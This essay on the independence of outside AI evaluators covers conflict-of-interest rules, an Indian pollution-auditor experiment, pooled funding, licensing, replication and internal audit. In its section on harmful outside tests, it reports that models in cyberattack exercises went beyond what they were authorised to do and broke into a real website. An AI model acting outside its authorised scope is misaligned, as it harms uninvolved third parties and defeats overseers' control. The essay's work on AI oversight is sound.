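The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* appeared on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. More than 200 researchers eventually signed it. According to the letter, developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, and those organisations should not have "other significant commercial business" with those developers or accept any reward that depends on the findings. Evaluators should also disclose any remaining conflicts and take steps to reduce them.

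The letter also recommends that each developer embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. The organisations should be able to speak directly to the board and have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report, which would protect them better than a promise not to retaliate.

Some signatories have an interest of their own, because a ban on other commercial business would exclude Accenture, a competitor far bigger than their nonprofits. These signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and staff members of METR and SecureBio, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The argument is still sound, and Congress acted on much the same reasoning after Enron, when it barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

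The developers' public positions are more permissive. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". In October it added that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Reuters, OpenAI wants assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, which would still allow them to have such conflicts.

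Anthropic's test and the letter's test can give opposite results. Accenture is large enough that it could plausibly claim not to depend on Anthropic, but it clearly has other business with the company. METR has no such business, yet it depends on Anthropic's models and records for much of its work. A strict reading of "operationally dependent" might exclude almost every evaluator that studies unreleased models, since they all need the developer to give them access. Only a legal right of access would remove that dependence, but funding from another source could end financial dependence much sooner.

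### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules:

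- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent technicians returned to some plants and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when in fact 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were picking convenient numbers. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both systems, so an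 influx of more honest auditors can't be the whole explanation.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest change relative to how much plants normally differ. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. Because several rules changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

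**Paying from a pool** is probably the easiest part to copy. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors of general-purpose AI. But few companies build frontier models, so a voluntary fund would have few contributors. If one of three equal contributors left after a bad report, the fund would lose a third of its income, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

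**Random assignment** is harder. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, and few of them can test for any particular danger. Even a draw among three qualified evaluators would be useful, because a developer would have only a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient one. But developers have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, with three evaluators and three developers, the last developer in the draw would get whoever was left. Frequent draws would also waste much of what an embedded team learns about a company.

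Back-checks suit smokestacks because a technician can repeat the measurement, but nobody can remeasure METR's judgement that a model could have hidden a bad aim. There are also too few reviews to sample. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year, so a 20 per cent sample would be a single review. It would make more sense to check parts of every review, for instance by having someone else reread a random tenth of the transcripts or repeat the calculation behind a major finding.

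The problem also differs from the one in Gujarat, where auditors reported false numbers. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do that. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to choose a safe question or soften a sentence. METR and Redwood Research said that worries about deterring developers influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face investigation. A back-check can catch a wrong number much more easily than it can catch a question the evaluator never asked.

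Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise or close a factory, which is partly why more honest reports changed the factories' behaviour. The same reform at an AI developer might make reports more honest without changing what the developer does.

### When an outside test causes harm

Evaluators can do damage even when they have no conflict of interest. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two outside tests in which its models reached real systems.

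The UK AI Security Institute ran one of them, a set of simulated cyberattacks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off their hacking filters to measure what they could do unfiltered. It told the models which simulated networks to attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In 19 cases, models went beyond what the institute had authorised. Two cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began, contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI six days later.

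Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to seal off its environment and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real website.

The institute was responsible for opening the connection and for the gap in its instructions, which it identified as a possible contributing cause. Irregular was responsible for a connection it didn't know was there. OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders run risky tests, and afterwards it promised to review how it approves internet access, handles requests for weaker safeguards and decides when a test must stop. Ideally, a developer would settle these matters before such a test. The website's owner had not agreed to any of the testing. This account comes from OpenAI, which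 benefits if readers blame the test set-up more than the model, although OpenAI also describes what its model did wrong.

Developers have made the same kind of mistake, as Anthropic did when a miscommunication left its test environments online. But OpenAI invited outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, while its account of the Irregular case relied on Irregular's own unfinished investigation. If outside scrutiny is necessary when a developer loses control of a model, it is hard to see why an evaluator should investigate itself.

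### METR's own security incidents

Evaluators also have to protect what developers give them. In late August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year and said it believed the attackers had accessed no sensitive information in either.

The first began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had let an AI write most of the application, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the public for several days. An attacker found the server, obtained a key to METR's account for public models and used the account for about three weeks. This was the theft that consumed about $600,000 in free credits.

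METR says it failed to notice partly because its staff were used to very heavy use and odd error messages, which are both common when testing unreleased models. The internal dashboard also did not show everyone the requests that the developer had blocked for exceeding usage limits. Because METR wasn't paying, there was no bill that might have alerted staff, and the key had no spending limit. Free access, which gives METR a reason to stay friendly with developers, had also removed an ordinary safeguard.

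In May, attackers who were apparently after money searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database should have contained only data from public models, but it also contained some sensitive data. METR took the faulty service down, restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, and learned of the problem only when an independent researcher reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

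METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual use. It also deserves credit for publishing embarrassing details that few people would have learned otherwise. It showed the post to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes after their comments.

METR had a SOC 2 Type I security certificate, for which an outside accountant examines whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. Testing whether they work over the following months requires a Type II report. The certificate was reasonable to have, but a developer that relied on it alone would have learned little about a researcher's personal server.

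### Too few qualified people

More money won't quickly produce more evaluators. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) noted. Someone who has trained a frontier model has usually worked for one of these companies, may still own shares in it and probably has friends there. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they examine.

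Strict conflict rules would therefore exclude some of the best people. METR's new policy tries to balance "required skills and potential bias". That leaves room for judgement, and an organisation short of staff will be tempted to decide in favour of skill. METR could at least divide the work so that, for example, a former Anthropic engineer explains to its team how a training run works, while someone without that history grades the company's argument.

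The field is growing. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. But new staff need experienced colleagues to learn from, and developers want those same people in their offices. Evaluators who expand quickly to meet demand may run more tests with less care.

### Licensing evaluators

A licensing body could bar careless or dependent firms from calling themselves auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set up "independent verification organisations" to check developers. Fathom, which helped draft the language, proposes that the government license and authorise them to test whether companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI supports that part of the bill. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state register of AI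 auditors.

Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the incentive, but licensing evaluators doesn't remove it. Gujarat's auditors needed the state's approval, but they still reported false numbers when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

It is also unclear what a licence should certify. An early UK AISI statement judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. If experts can't yet agree on what a good evaluation would prove, an examiner can hardly test whether a firm knows how to do one. A licensing body could start with things it can check, such as security, conflicts of interest and record-keeping. It might also test competence with auditing games, in which applicants look for faults planted in a model, and count both the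 faults they find and the false alarms they raise. This would measure more than a written exam, but somebody would have to keep building new models because applicants would soon hear about the old ones.

Accenture could bear these costs more easily than a nonprofit with ten employees. A demanding licence could leave developers with fewer evaluators to choose from, and those left might be the ones with the most business outside evaluation.

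### Auditing the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The board sets standards, inspects a selection of each firm's audits and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes a similar board for AI. He thinks it could pay private-sector salaries to attract specialists while keeping the public powers to impose fines and withdraw accreditation. He also worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit. Such a board could discourage this.

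In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it examined, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39 per cent. The board often picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Inspection uncovered many weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but two decades after the board began, large, established firms working to detailed standards still had them.

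The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. An AI equivalent would supervise far fewer firms and need much less money, but even a small one would need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and it would have to recruit them from the few dozen organisations it inspects or from the developers. The PCAOB has had a similar problem. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information, some of it from former PCAOB staff, about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

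Whoever oversees the evaluators also needs independent funding. AVERI, Brundage's institute, plans to do some of this work through "soft pressure", without legal powers. Its published list of funders includes Fathom, an AI insurance company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides most of its funding. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the companies that have offered it free use of their models. These ties matter less in a think tank than they would in a body that could put an evaluator out of business.

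Existing public institutions can check an overseer, so there need not be an endless series of further overseers. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and Congress can question its officials and change the law. An AI board could answer to an existing regulator in the same way.

### Publishing methods and repeating the work

Other researchers can do some of the checking for free if evaluators publish enough detail. UK AISI guidance advises evaluators to report enough for others to replicate their results, to use report templates, and to check transcripts for problems even when resources are short. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what they are trying to measure and why their test measures it. A score on a hacking test, for example, might mostly reflect how well a model uses one unfamiliar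 tool.

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers test conditions and conflicts of interest. For example, in its disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio reported that it had reduced the scope of its work to fit the five business days of testing OpenAI had agreed to, and then got only four. SecureBio also noted that, according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Knowing this, even a reader who can't judge the biology can give the result less weight. Brundage, whose staff helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard".

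Full publication would spoil any test that has to stay secret from developers. Evaluators could publish the method and a few sample tasks, and show the rest only to a second evaluator. Publishing also takes staff time that a team with four days to run the whole test doesn't have.

A second evaluator could go further and repeat some of the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, distinguishes between confirmatory assessments, which examine how someone carried out an assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and robustness assessments, which use independent methods. Its members apply this distinction to developers' own tests, but it would work for evaluators' tests too. A confirmatory assessment is cheaper, and might have caught METR's mistaken account of Anthropic's staff survey if the second team had seen the original answers. A team using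 its own methods would be more likely to notice that everyone had been asking the wrong question.

By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, a frontier developer could easily afford to repeat a basic audit in full. The bigger drawbacks are that its staff would have to answer similar questions twice and that its secrets would be more likely to leak. If each of five evaluators independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak that year would be about 10 per cent. Developers could limit the risk by giving the second team only the records behind the most important findings.

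Someone other than the developer or the first evaluator should choose the second evaluator. Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is non-exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If the same few firms check one another's work at every company, each will have a reason to soften its criticism of the others.

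### What internal auditors can add

Developers can also employ their own auditors. An internal audit department checks whether the rest of the company follows its rules, and usually reports to the board so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and seven got zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in much detail.

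Unlike outside evaluators, internal auditors are at the company all year, already know its vocabulary, and can read material on model architecture without anyone worrying that it will reach a rival. They could check every month whether test environments are sealed, while an outside team might check once. They could also check the evaluators to some extent, for example by asking whether a visiting team's accounts stopped working after it left.

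An AI company pays its internal auditors and can dismiss them, and they don't normally publish what they find, so an outside evaluator shouldn't simply accept their conclusions. Financial auditors may use internal auditors' work only after assessing its quality, usually by repeating some of it. An outside evaluator could do the same, and ask for every warning the internal auditors sent to the board in the past year, along with management's replies. If there were no warnings, the evaluator should find out whether anyone had been looking for problems.
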